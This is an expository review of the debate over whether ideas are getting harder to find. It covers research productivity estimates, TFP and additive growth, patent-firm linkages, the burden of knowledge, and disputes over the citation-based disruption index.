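In a reply included in Guzey's essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, but say their claim is about exponential growth, which underlies the long rise in living standards. They argue that their case is even stronger where progress is only linear, because exponentially growing research is then producing less than exponential growth. They also ask whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

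This is a good defence of the claim about growth. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant. But the reply doesn't support the broader claim that the same economists made in a business magazine, that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find", because they never counted such ideas. The economist Brad DeLong raised a similar doubt in *Should-Read* (2017) when the working paper appeared. He accepted the result in the units chosen but asked why those units should be the benchmark. One answer is that Romer's theory makes a prediction about percentage growth, so a test of it has to use percentages.

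### Total factor productivity as a gauge of innovation

New technologies can replace exhausted ones, so the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find depends on national total factor productivity (TFP). Guzey and colleagues think economists should never use TFP to measure innovation.

American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The formula used by Bloom and colleagues gives negative research productivity for that period, which would mean that research had made technology worse. Recessions may explain much of the fall in American TFP, but in some countries TFP stagnated for far longer. Italy's was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled.

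Income can rise while TFP stays flat, because workers can produce more by using more capital. Italian firms very likely had better technology in 2019 than in 1970, but slow adoption of new methods or a worse allocation of labour and capital probably cancelled out the gains. TFP is therefore a poor guide to invention over a single decade, or in a country that is not using the best available technology.

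TFP also misses much of the value of free digital goods. Sales of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards GDP, while Wikipedia, which has more than 60 times as many articles, earns almost nothing from its readers. When readers switched, they gained a more useful product and measured output fell. Official statistics can also miss investment in software. An article summarised in International Productivity Monitor (2026) estimates that this omission may lower measured American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year.

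These errors are too small to explain the American trend. TFP growth averaged 1.82% a year in the 1930s and 1.01% in 2000–14, while research effort rose 23-fold. If the full 1.6 points were added to growth in the later period alone, research productivity would still have fallen 16-fold, compared with 41-fold in the published figures. Constant research productivity would have required true TFP growth of about 42% a year. Guzey and colleagues imagine an economist who would rather give up half of a $200,000 salary than the internet. Even if the internet had doubled everyone's real income over 30 years, it would have added only about 2.3 points a year to growth.

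### Additive growth

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) accepts TFP as a measure but questions whether it ever grew exponentially. It finds that American TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has since risen by about 0.0245 each year. That was 2.45% growth at the start, but only about half as much after 40 years, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the well-known productivity slowdown is an illusion, because economists were expecting a constant percentage growth rate that had never existed.

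Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to TFP data for 1947–83 and used each to predict TFP up to 2019. The straight line came much closer. In a sample of 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. Over longer periods, the slope of the line changes. The annual increment more than tripled in the United States around 1930, after electrification, and British data show earlier breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. TFP may therefore grow linearly for a century at a time, but not over several centuries.

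A forum participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a reanalysis in which exponential curves fit long-run trends better than straight lines. According to that reanalysis, the straight line does well on recent data mainly because of how each model treats random errors. *Is Growth Additive?*, a later paper by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), partly answers this objection. They gave the exponential model a 90% prior probability, and by 2022 the American data had shifted nearly all of it to the additive model. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who modified Romer's model.) The result held when they let the size of random shocks change over time. The additive model also did better in a simple comparison of ten-year forecasts, with a typical error of 0.26 against 0.40 for the exponential model. The evidence was ambiguous for China,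 and Ireland was an exception.

If TFP growth is additive, falling percentage growth needs no special explanation. But it remains unclear why so many more researchers produce the same annual increment. If that increment has been constant since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, the absolute gain per researcher fell about 23-fold. Both papers on additive growth acknowledge that they do not explain this.

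Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero, which is equivalent to β being close to 1. With those values, the growth equation produces constant increments only if research effort is also constant. But effort rose 23-fold while TFP rose three- to fivefold, so if λ is 1, β must be between 3 and 4 to fit the equation. This is consistent with the case-study estimate of 3.4. Additive growth is therefore evidence against Romer's model, but not against the version with diminishing returns.

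### Whose research counts

Estimates of the fall in research productivity for chips range from 8-fold to about 350-fold, depending on whose spending counts as research effort. The highest estimate includes only Intel and its rival AMD, so the lowest deserves more weight. The lowest scales each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

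Even semiconductor research often has little to do with transistor density. Guzey and colleagues print a letter from someone who worked at two of the companies in the data, who points out that chip firms also develop sensors, radio components and power supplies, which need different manufacturing processes. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia account for 102,000 of the effective researchers in the 2014 data, although they design chips and pay others to make them.

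Guzey and colleagues show how a series of adjustments could remove the fall. They start from the 8-fold estimate and halve it, assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes. Then they suppose that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people moved into software, and that this cuts ideas per person by a factor of four. That leaves one researcher today for each one in 1971. Finally, they assume that ageing companies have become half as effective, which turns the fall into a twofold rise.

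Only the 8-fold starting point comes from data about the industry's research. The fourfold talent effect comes from studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which the top quarter of a percent were at least six times as likely to earn patents or science doctorates as those just inside the top 1%. Nobody has shown that chip researchers' ability declined by the assumed amount. The adjustment for ageing companies doesn't correct the count of researchers. If bureaucracy makes a researcher half as effective, research productivity has still fallen, though not because ideas are harder to find.

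### Talent, wages and equipment

Dividing spending by a wage adjusts for talent only if pay reflects ability, which Guzey and colleagues doubt. Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If ten brilliant researchers leave a field and 1,000 ordinary ones replace them, each paid a fifth as much, measured effort rises 20-fold, even if the newcomers together find no more ideas than the original ten.

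The choice of wage creates a smaller problem. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate pay understates how fast the wage for a given level of talent has risen. Measured research effort would then grow too fast, which would exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of graduate pay and got similar results. An error in the wage series is therefore unlikely to explain the measured fall, but this doesn't answer the objection that pay fails to track talent.

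Discoveries in other fields can also help a field advance without appearing in its research budget, as when better materials science leads to better chips. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help raises measured research productivity, so it can't explain a fall unless it was greater in the early years, and they know of no evidence that it was. But they applied this reasoning inconsistently. They left out gene sequencing partly because better computers had contributed to its progress, although chip factories also depend on computers.

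Growiec, McAdam and Mućk note in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (2022) that most growth models treat researchers as the only input to research. Converting all spending into "effective researchers" includes the cost of equipment, but treats a dollar spent on a microscope like a dollar of salary. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (2023), they estimated the contributions of researchers and equipment separately for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, meaning that extra researchers are a poor replacement for missing equipment. The productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year, and they concluded that research equipment had become scarce, not that ideas had become harder to find.

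They measured output by patent applications, however, and Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2025) quotes a study in which patents per researcher rise even without a separate adjustment for equipment. The positive trend may therefore come as much from counting patents as from counting equipment. The estimate does suggest that a field could hire many more people and gain little unless it also bought more equipment.

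### Duplication

Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 0.75 to allow for duplicated research. At that value, an 18-fold increase in chip research counts as 18^0.75, or 8.7-fold, and research productivity falls by the same factor. For the American economy, the 23-fold increase in research counts as 10.5-fold, which reduces the fall in productivity from 41-fold to about 19-fold. Productivity declines in both cases for any λ above zero, because research effort rose and percentage growth did not. In cotton-seed research, though, a λ below about 0.44 would turn the fall into a rise, because the growth rate of yields nearly tripled.

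The value of λ affects whether shrinking the field would reverse the decline in research productivity. It would if the decline came from duplicated work, but not if researchers had used up the easier ideas.

### Conclusions that do not depend on the choices

In percentage terms, research productivity fell in chips, in the American economy and in every crop, except cotton under the broader measure. The decline holds for any λ above zero in chips and the economy, and at λ = 0.75 in the crops. The chip result also holds for every definition of research spending that Bloom and colleagues tried, and only a large and so far undocumented loss of talent could reverse it. A constant number of researchers has therefore not been enough to sustain constant percentage growth.

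The stronger claim, that a researcher now achieves less even in absolute terms, holds for most of the crop measures and for American TFP but not for chips. The sizes of the declines are much less certain, and it makes little sense to rank fields by them, because the 18-fold fall in chips and the 5-fold fall in cancer research are based on different measures over different periods.

For chips, estimates of how much research effort grew differ by a factor of more than three, but the returns to research, r, vary less. Here r is the number of times transistor density doubled for each doubling of effort. Density doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014. If effort rose 8-fold, it doubled three times, and r is about 6.7. If effort rose 26-fold, as in the broadest industry-wide measure, it doubled 4.7 times, and r is about 4.3.

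## Company records of research, patents and growth

Growth per researcher can fall because researchers find fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth. The case studies can't separate these possibilities, since most of them compare research effort directly with final results such as crop yields or TFP. Breeders may develop better seeds every year, but yields will stagnate if farmers don't buy them, as Karthik Tadepalli points out in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to observe the step in between by counting patents. Their approach splits the ratio in two:

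growth / research = (patents / research) × (growth / patents)

The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* explains why data on growth and research alone cannot show whether ideas are getting harder to find or each advance is adding less to output. If productivity rises with technology as A^σ, a lower σ means each advance adds less to output, and steady growth is σ·λ·g_S / β. Bloom and colleagues set σ to 1 and attributed the shortfall in growth to β. But with λ at 1, a β of 3 and a σ of 1 give the same growth as a β of 1 and a σ of one third.

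### From research to patents

Fort and colleagues linked American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private non-farm businesses with employees, covering 1977 to 2021. Most earlier studies used publicly listed companies, whose share of domestic patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. The Census panel covers 89% of domestic patents at the start and 85% at the end. In the panel, manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as firms in software, professional services and wholesale trade patented more. This shift is largely hidden in data on listed companies alone.

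Research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 2.9-fold. Across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies they ended slightly below where they began, which helps explain why economists in the 1990s thought patents were getting more expensive. The figure for all firms is incomplete, because research spending comes from government surveys of firms that hold only 59% to 65% of patents. Until 1992, these surveys covered only manufacturers known to do research. Tadepalli cautions that patents per dollar vary too much to be sure they rose, though they clearly did not fall as steeply as growth per researcher.

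Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. They estimated the elasticity of patents to research, which is the percentage increase in patents associated with a 1% increase in a firm's accumulated research spending. It rose from 0.26 in 1977–81 to 0.48 in 2012–16 (0.51 in the paper's appendix). A firm that doubled this spending would have had about 20% more patents in the first period and about 40% more in the last. Because the elasticity stayed below 1, each firm still faced diminishing returns to its own research, though less severe ones than before. These are correlations, and a firm with unusually good prospects might increase both its research and its patenting.

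To cover firms outside the surveys, Fort and colleagues also measured research by the payroll of laboratories, of professional and management offices, and of whole companies. The elasticities were flat or rising in almost every case, and the one based on whole-company payroll rose from 0.46 to 0.62.

Fort and colleagues then tested whether the average firm patented less than expected from its research. It did so consistently in only two of 18 comparisons, but one of these was the most direct, between patents granted and research spending. In that comparison, patents grew much more slowly than expected from rising budgets and rising elasticities. They concede that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. It also weakens the evidence from the rising elasticity, because the gap in patenting between firms with larger and smaller research budgets widened while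 the baseline level common to all firms fell.

### From patents to growth

In the 2025 version, Fort and colleagues tested the connection between patents and growth only for listed companies. The revision, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2026, extends the test to all patenting firms and adds labour productivity, measured as sales per worker. In 1977–82, if one firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's over the five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. It had already reached 4.7 points in 1982–87, so the connection did not strengthen steadily, but it shows no sign of a long decline.

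The revision also leaves out a result that pointed the other way. The 2025 version valued each listed company's patents by the jump in its share price when the patent office granted them. The elasticity of this value to total payroll fell from 0.61 to 0.32, and its elasticity to research spending fell from 0.28 to about zero. Firms that increased their research no longer saw the total value of their patents rise as a result, although the value common to all firms' patents rose. Fort and colleagues suggested that firms might be finding it harder to turn ideas into growth. Tadepalli describes the result as a fall in the value of the average patent, which Fort and colleagues did not measure.

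Growth unrelated to patents is the part that declined in the revised results. Fort and colleagues divided the sales growth of patenting firms into the amounts predicted by patents, by employment and by everything else:

| Five-year period | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5% | 1% | 9% | −15% |
| 1982–87 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
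| 1987–92 | 27% | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 1992–97 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

Patents predicted 1 to 4 points of growth in every period, and about 27% of the total over the 40 years. The contribution of everything else turned negative after 2007. The apparent size of this decline depends on the starting date. In the comparison based on sales per worker, growth unrelated to patents rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its 1977–82 level. The peak is also partly artificial, because the Census Bureau added finance, insurance and real estate to its sales data in 1992. There is good evidence of a decline since the 1990s, but not of one across the whole period.

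### How growth per researcher could still fall

Research spending rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar 1.5-fold, so the number of patents rose roughly 4.4-fold. Because growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, growth per patent must have fallen by about three quarters, even though the connection between patents and growth within firms did not weaken.

Both can be true because the firm-level comparison uses percentages. A firm with 100 patents increases its stock by 10% when it obtains 10 more, but a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more for the same percentage increase. If sales growth depends on the percentage increase, each patent adds less growth as the stock gets larger. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities concern the number of new patents and do not imply that more research makes the stock grow at a faster rate.

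This is the same dispute over percentages and fixed amounts, applied to patents. As with transistors, output per researcher can rise in absolute terms while percentage growth per researcher falls, as happens when β is between 0 and 1. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against the claim that each researcher finds fewer ideas, but they don't support Romer's assumption.

Fort and colleagues reply that the national stock of patents has been growing faster since the 1970s, which they consider inconsistent with a steady decline as ideas accumulate. But for Romer's equation to hold, the stock's growth rate would have to rise in proportion to research effort, not just rise.

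### Whether patents have become a cheaper unit

All of this depends on a patent representing about as much invention now as it did in 1977. Clancy notes in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* that IBM received more patents than any other company for many years, though few people would call it the most innovative company in America. Some important inventions were never patented, and some patents appear to cover junk.

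Kalyani (2022) makes a more specific objection in *The Creativity Decline*. He measured each patent's creativity by the share of its two-word phrases that had not appeared in earlier patents. Mentioning "cloud computing" would make a patent count as creative in 2007, when the phrase first appeared, but not later. By this measure, the average patent has become dramatically less creative, and only creative patents are associated with significant gains in a firm's productivity. If he is right, counting patents hides a decline in ideas.

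Fort and colleagues tried to account for patent quality. They counted citations from other companies' patents within five years, excluding a company's citations of itself because these may reflect clusters of patents meant to block competitors. They also counted "breakthroughs", patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar over the period. The elasticity of citations to research spending rose from 0.31 to 0.43, and that of breakthroughs rose from 0.16 to 0.38, although the breakthrough estimates are imprecise.

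Neither measure fully addresses Kalyani's argument. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fort and colleagues cite evidence that the meaning of citations has changed, as a small number of patents now make most of them. The breakthrough measure adjusts for each year's average novelty before ranking patents, so it would miss a decline that affected all of a year's patents equally. Breakthroughs per dollar also surged in the early 1990s, during the boom in personal computers and the internet, and then collapsed. Comparing only the first and last periods hides that surge and collapse. Data for both measures end with patents filed in 2011.

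Their better reply is that firms that added patents gained at least as much productivity as before, when they should have gained less if new patents were worth much less than old ones. This supports treating patents as a sign of a firm's success, but it doesn't prove that the patents caused the growth, because successful companies may file more of them.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, avoid the problem by comparing research directly with productivity in American manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018. They find the returns to a firm's own research rose sharply. But a firm's returns can include sales taken from competitors, so they may rise without a matching gain for the economy.

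### What might be holding growth back

Fort and colleagues suspect that growth unrelated to patents declined because firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, but they did not test this explanation. A company's patents might raise its own productivity as much as ever while competitors and customers learn less from them.

Research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates supports this explanation. The two modeled competition between leading and lagging firms and compared four possible causes of declining business dynamism: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which laggards catch up. In their model, the decline came almost entirely from laggards catching up more slowly. Akcigit and Ates interpret this as slower diffusion of knowledge, but Tadepalli objects that the model measures only whether laggards catch up, and laggards might fail to do so for other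 reasons.

One such reason is market power. Firms with more than 10,000 employees held about 70% of breakthrough patents in the late 1970s, less than 60% in the 1990s and 67% in the 2010s. The recovery in their share coincided with the weak growth after 2007, and Fort and colleagues suggest that these firms may have become better at keeping others from using their ideas. The financial crisis, which began in the same years, could also explain the weak growth. Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* (2026), cite research showing that market leaders are more likely than other firms to have political connections and less likely to innovate. They also cite a study co-written by Goldschlag that found federal regulation alone could not explain the decline in dynamism.

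Companies may also be using research against one another. Leonid Kogan and colleagues found in 2017 that a firm's productivity rises with the value of its own patents and falls with the value of its competitors' patents. Ando and colleagues conclude that rivals' research now makes a firm's innovations obsolete sooner, so more of its spending goes to replacing what it has lost. Ordinary competition to make a better product would have the same effect, so neither result shows that firms deliberately conduct defensive research.

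The last explanation is that innovative firms no longer expand at the expense of others. National productivity rises when the best firms gain market share, even if no individual firm improves. Tadepalli cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. Similarly, in the Census panel, patenting firms' sales grew faster than other firms' for most of the period from 1987 to 2002, but this advantage then disappeared, and by the 2010s their sales were growing more slowly than other firms'. This shift cannot be the whole explanation, because growth in sales per worker also slowed within patenting firms.

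Some of the missing growth may have occurred abroad. The panel counts only sales by American establishments, and many American companies now design products at home and manufacture them overseas.

These explanations fit national TFP and company sales much better than they fit computer chips. Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on processors, and that count doesn't depend on how many customers buy the chips or how quickly competitors copy the design. Market obstacles therefore can't explain why it took 18 times as much research to keep transistor density growing at the same rate.

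### What more researchers would achieve

Goldschlag and Ozimek apply the findings to the possibility that AI systems will work as millions of additional scientists. Adding researchers would be the natural remedy if a shortage of ideas were holding back growth. But if the main obstacles come after invention, many new ideas might not produce a productivity boom unless other firms adopt them and innovative firms can grow. They do not claim that AI will fail to raise growth, and they note that it could also raise growth by making existing goods and services cheaper to provide.

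The historical ratio of growth to research effort already reflects any losses between invention and use. A forecast that uses this ratio to estimate the growth from extra researchers therefore accounts for those losses, provided they do not get worse. They might get worse if research expanded suddenly, because companies need time to reorganise, train staff and replace equipment, and a tenfold increase in inventions would not by itself make them do this ten times faster.

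The same reasoning makes the outlook for invention more favourable. If part of the fall in growth per researcher came from what happens after invention, the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy overstates how quickly ideas become harder to find. More researchers could then advance technology faster than that estimate implies, even if national income responded slowly. This matters most where inventors use their own results, as when an AI company applies a better training method to its next model without waiting for others to adopt it.

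## Evidence from papers, patents and inventors' careers

Patents and scientific papers name the people who did the work and cite the earlier work they relied on. Researchers can use the names to study whether inventing now takes longer training and larger teams, and the citations may show whether new work changes a field's direction or extends what already exists.

### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) gives a reason why progress could take more effort even if good ideas never ran out. (He is not the Charles Jones who modified Romer's model.) People are born with little knowledge, and the more a field advances, the more they must learn to reach its frontier. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones's example is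 the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third specialist, Federico Faggin.

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999.

| Measure | Change | Technology categories with the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 of 36 |
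| Age at first patent | rose by 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | fell by about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

The age figures are the least reliable. Patents don't list birth dates, so Jones matched inventors' names and postcodes with a public website of birthdays. He found birth dates for about 56,000 of the 224,000 inventors, and they were not a random sample.

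Teams might also have grown for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper communication. To check, Jones measured the "tree" of earlier patents behind each patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams, and their inventors changed field less often. But inventors in almost every category obtained their first patent at about 29, however much knowledge lay behind it. Jones suggests that people avoid fields that require much more training for the same income, so inventors in deeper fields specialise more narrowly instead. He built his model to fit these facts, so they are not independent evidence for it.

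The changes look too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. If 2.33 people now do what 1.73 did, inventions per inventor fell by 26% in about 25 years, or a little over 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues put the fall for the American economy at about 5% a year. Starting two thirds of a year later each decade shortens a 30-year career by only about 2% per decade. Specialists may also have less valuable ideas than generalists, but these records don't measure any such difference.

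The delay is larger among the most successful. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) examines Nobel laureates and other noted inventors. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2011), the average age at which they did their celebrated work rose by six years over the twentieth century. Over the same period, they became less productive when young and did not make up for it after early middle age.

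In Jones's model, a growing burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a dwindling supply of good ideas. Either can make β positive, so we can't tell them apart by estimating β. The difference could matter if machines did the research, because a program that has already learned a field can be copied, while each new person has to learn it from the beginning.

### The disruption index

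Other researchers use citations to judge whether a paper changed the direction of its field. If it made earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing what it built on. The disruption index, or CD index, turns this idea into a number between −1 and 1:

CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
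- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose five later papers cite a paper, its references, or both. Three cite only the paper, one cites the paper and a reference, and one cites only a reference. The score is (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.4. Small changes to this example show how the score can move for reasons unrelated to the paper's content.

| Version of the example | n_i | n_j | n_k | CD |
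|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ten more papers cite only the references | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.13 |
| Two of the three papers in n_i also cite a reference | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.4 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to about 25 million papers and 3.5 million American patents, counting citations in the five years after publication. *Nature* published a revised version in 2023. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. Scores fell fastest early in each series. In titles, verbs such as "produce"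 and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "enhance".

INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 300 media reports on the result, as well as mentions in Congressional hearings and White House speeches. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) quote a *New York Times* headline about what had happened to all of science's big breakthroughs. The statistician Sharon Lohr argued in *Disruptive Research?* that the analysis did not support such alarm.

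Headlines about the paper left out its finding that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the number of ordinary ones rose sharply. These figures suggest that a far larger scientific workforce was producing about as many breakthroughs as before. New drug approvals followed a similar pattern for decades.

### Citation inflation

The growth of science can lower the index automatically. As more papers appear, more of them cite any given paper's references, which raises n_k and pulls the score towards zero. Longer reference lists also make a paper that cites a new work more likely to cite one of that work's sources. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, conclude that the index falls systematically as research output grows. Bentley, Valverde and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing,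 or is it accelerating?*, note that the yearly average gives every paper equal weight, so a paper that scores −1 on two citations cancels out one that scores +1 on a thousand.

Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In one check they subtracted the number of references a paper makes from n_k, but this is a weak correction because a paper with 30 references might have an n_k of several hundred. Their better test shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number that each paper made and received. Real papers scored lower than shuffled ones, and the gap widened over time. A later reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), dropped n_k from the formula. Scores still fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one, so chance overlap between longer reference lists does not seem to explain the trend.

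The share of papers with a score above zero is another check, because n_k can shrink a score but can't change its sign. One analysis of 41 million papers found that this share fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020.

It is less clear whether the decline has continued. Petersen and colleagues later examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after adjustments, the trend was no larger than noise. According to The Economist, they also claim that disruptiveness may have increased after 2005. Their data start after the steepest part of the fall and leave out papers with fewer than ten references, so their results don't contradict an earlier decline.

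### Missing references

Vincent Holst and colleagues in Brussels raised a more damaging objection, which *Nature* published in August 2026, three years after they submitted it. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as the last row of the example shows. About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original study had that score. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 works with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain some. These errors were more common among older works, which made older work look more disruptive than it was.

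Holst's university, VUB, announced that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The title of the *Nature* comment makes a weaker claim, that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

Park and colleagues reply that the critics relied on a poor database. Park's team used the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, while the critics used SciSciNet, a free alternative with about three times as many works without references. A fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books about Captain Underpants. Of the 100 papers in the critics' sample, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Holst answers that his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and reached the same conclusion, but Funk says they did so improperly.

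Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model on the original data. Scores for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The decline is therefore statistically secure, but it is about four fifths smaller than the widely reported drop in the unadjusted averages, which was 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. Missing references do not account for all of that reduction, because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. For patents, the adjusted fall of 0.155 is roughly half the original.

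Machine-readable American patent records begin in 1976, so patents from the late 1970s appear to cite less earlier work than they did. When Macher and colleagues added the older references, they found a smaller decline in disruptiveness. They also found that highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology.

Missing references may also have distorted the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant. If the missing references inflated the early counts, the true number has risen.

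### The 2026 inventory

In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies with evidence on the trend and report that a large majority find a decline. They name eight full or partial exceptions, and their table contains at least one more, a rise among Asian journals. Most of the studies use citations, but some do not.

| What the study measured | Material | Result |
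|---|---|---|
| Seven versions of the citation index | Physics papers, 1893–2019 | Fell on six of the seven |
| Citations between court decisions | American case law, 1800–2000 | Fell from 0.807 to 0.003 |
| Wording of patents | American patents, 1930–2010 | Fell to about a quarter of its peak |
| How often rivals displace leading firms | American industries, 1970s–2010s | Rose until the late 1990s, then fell by more than half |
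| Similarity between products | 4,114 car models, 2014–2023 | Fell |
| Sound of recordings | 27,352 songs in the Brazilian style forró | Highest in the 1960s |
| Visual features | 11,000 Japanese prints | Fell overall, but stable within schools |

The total overstates the amount of independent support. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the inventory, which includes their own papers. Dozens of the studies apply similar formulas to the same few databases, so they share any faults in the data. Some entries are indirect evidence. One study found that large teams tend to build on existing work, and the inventory counts this as evidence of a decline because large teams have become more common. The entry for Holst and colleagues mentions the declines that remained in their regressions but leaves out their conclusion.

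The measures that don't rely on citations show that the decline is not purely an effect of how scientists cite, but they don't all follow the same timing. The rate at which leading firms were displaced was still rising in the 1980s, decades after the average score for papers had begun to fall. Also, a decline in the originality of forró music doesn't reveal much about how much effort a scientific discovery takes.

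Researchers also disagree about whether high scores identify breakthroughs at all. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argue that they usually don't in the social sciences. A high score there often reflects an old idea under a new label, or subfields that ignore each other's work. Nobel-winning papers do score higher than average, at 0.131 against 0.040, so the index carries some information about breakthroughs, but it is very noisy.

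### Large fields

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied how fields change as they grow, using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. As fields became larger, the share of disruptive papers dropped from about 49% to 13%, according to Wu and colleagues' inventory. Sobkowicz (2026) summarises the explanation in *Below the Surface*. When too many papers appear each year for anyone to read, researchers rely on the classics everyone already knows. The most-cited papers then gather more citations, and it is hard for new ideas to get noticed.

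If this is right, some of the fall in research productivity comes from the number of people working at once, not from the level of knowledge. In the growth equation it would appear as a low λ instead of a high β. Adding researchers to a crowded field would achieve little, but dividing them among smaller fields might help. The two effects are hard to separate because fields usually grow and accumulate knowledge at the same time. The evidence is also mixed, since Park and colleagues found in their 2021 preprint that papers were more disruptive in fields with a larger stock of earlier papers, while patents were less disruptive in fields with a larger stock of patents.

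### Concentration in computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, suggest that success can narrow a field. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract. They calculated a Gini coefficient for keyword use, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Over the full 36 years, 54% of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

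Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun as a separate idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. New nouns surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer. Each time the surge faded, and the number of nouns in use levelled off and then dropped, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The number has begun to bend downwards again since large language models became popular in 2022, though Lu and colleagues consider that period too short for a firm conclusion. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining the shapes of proteins, cryo-electron microscopy and the AI system AlphaFold.

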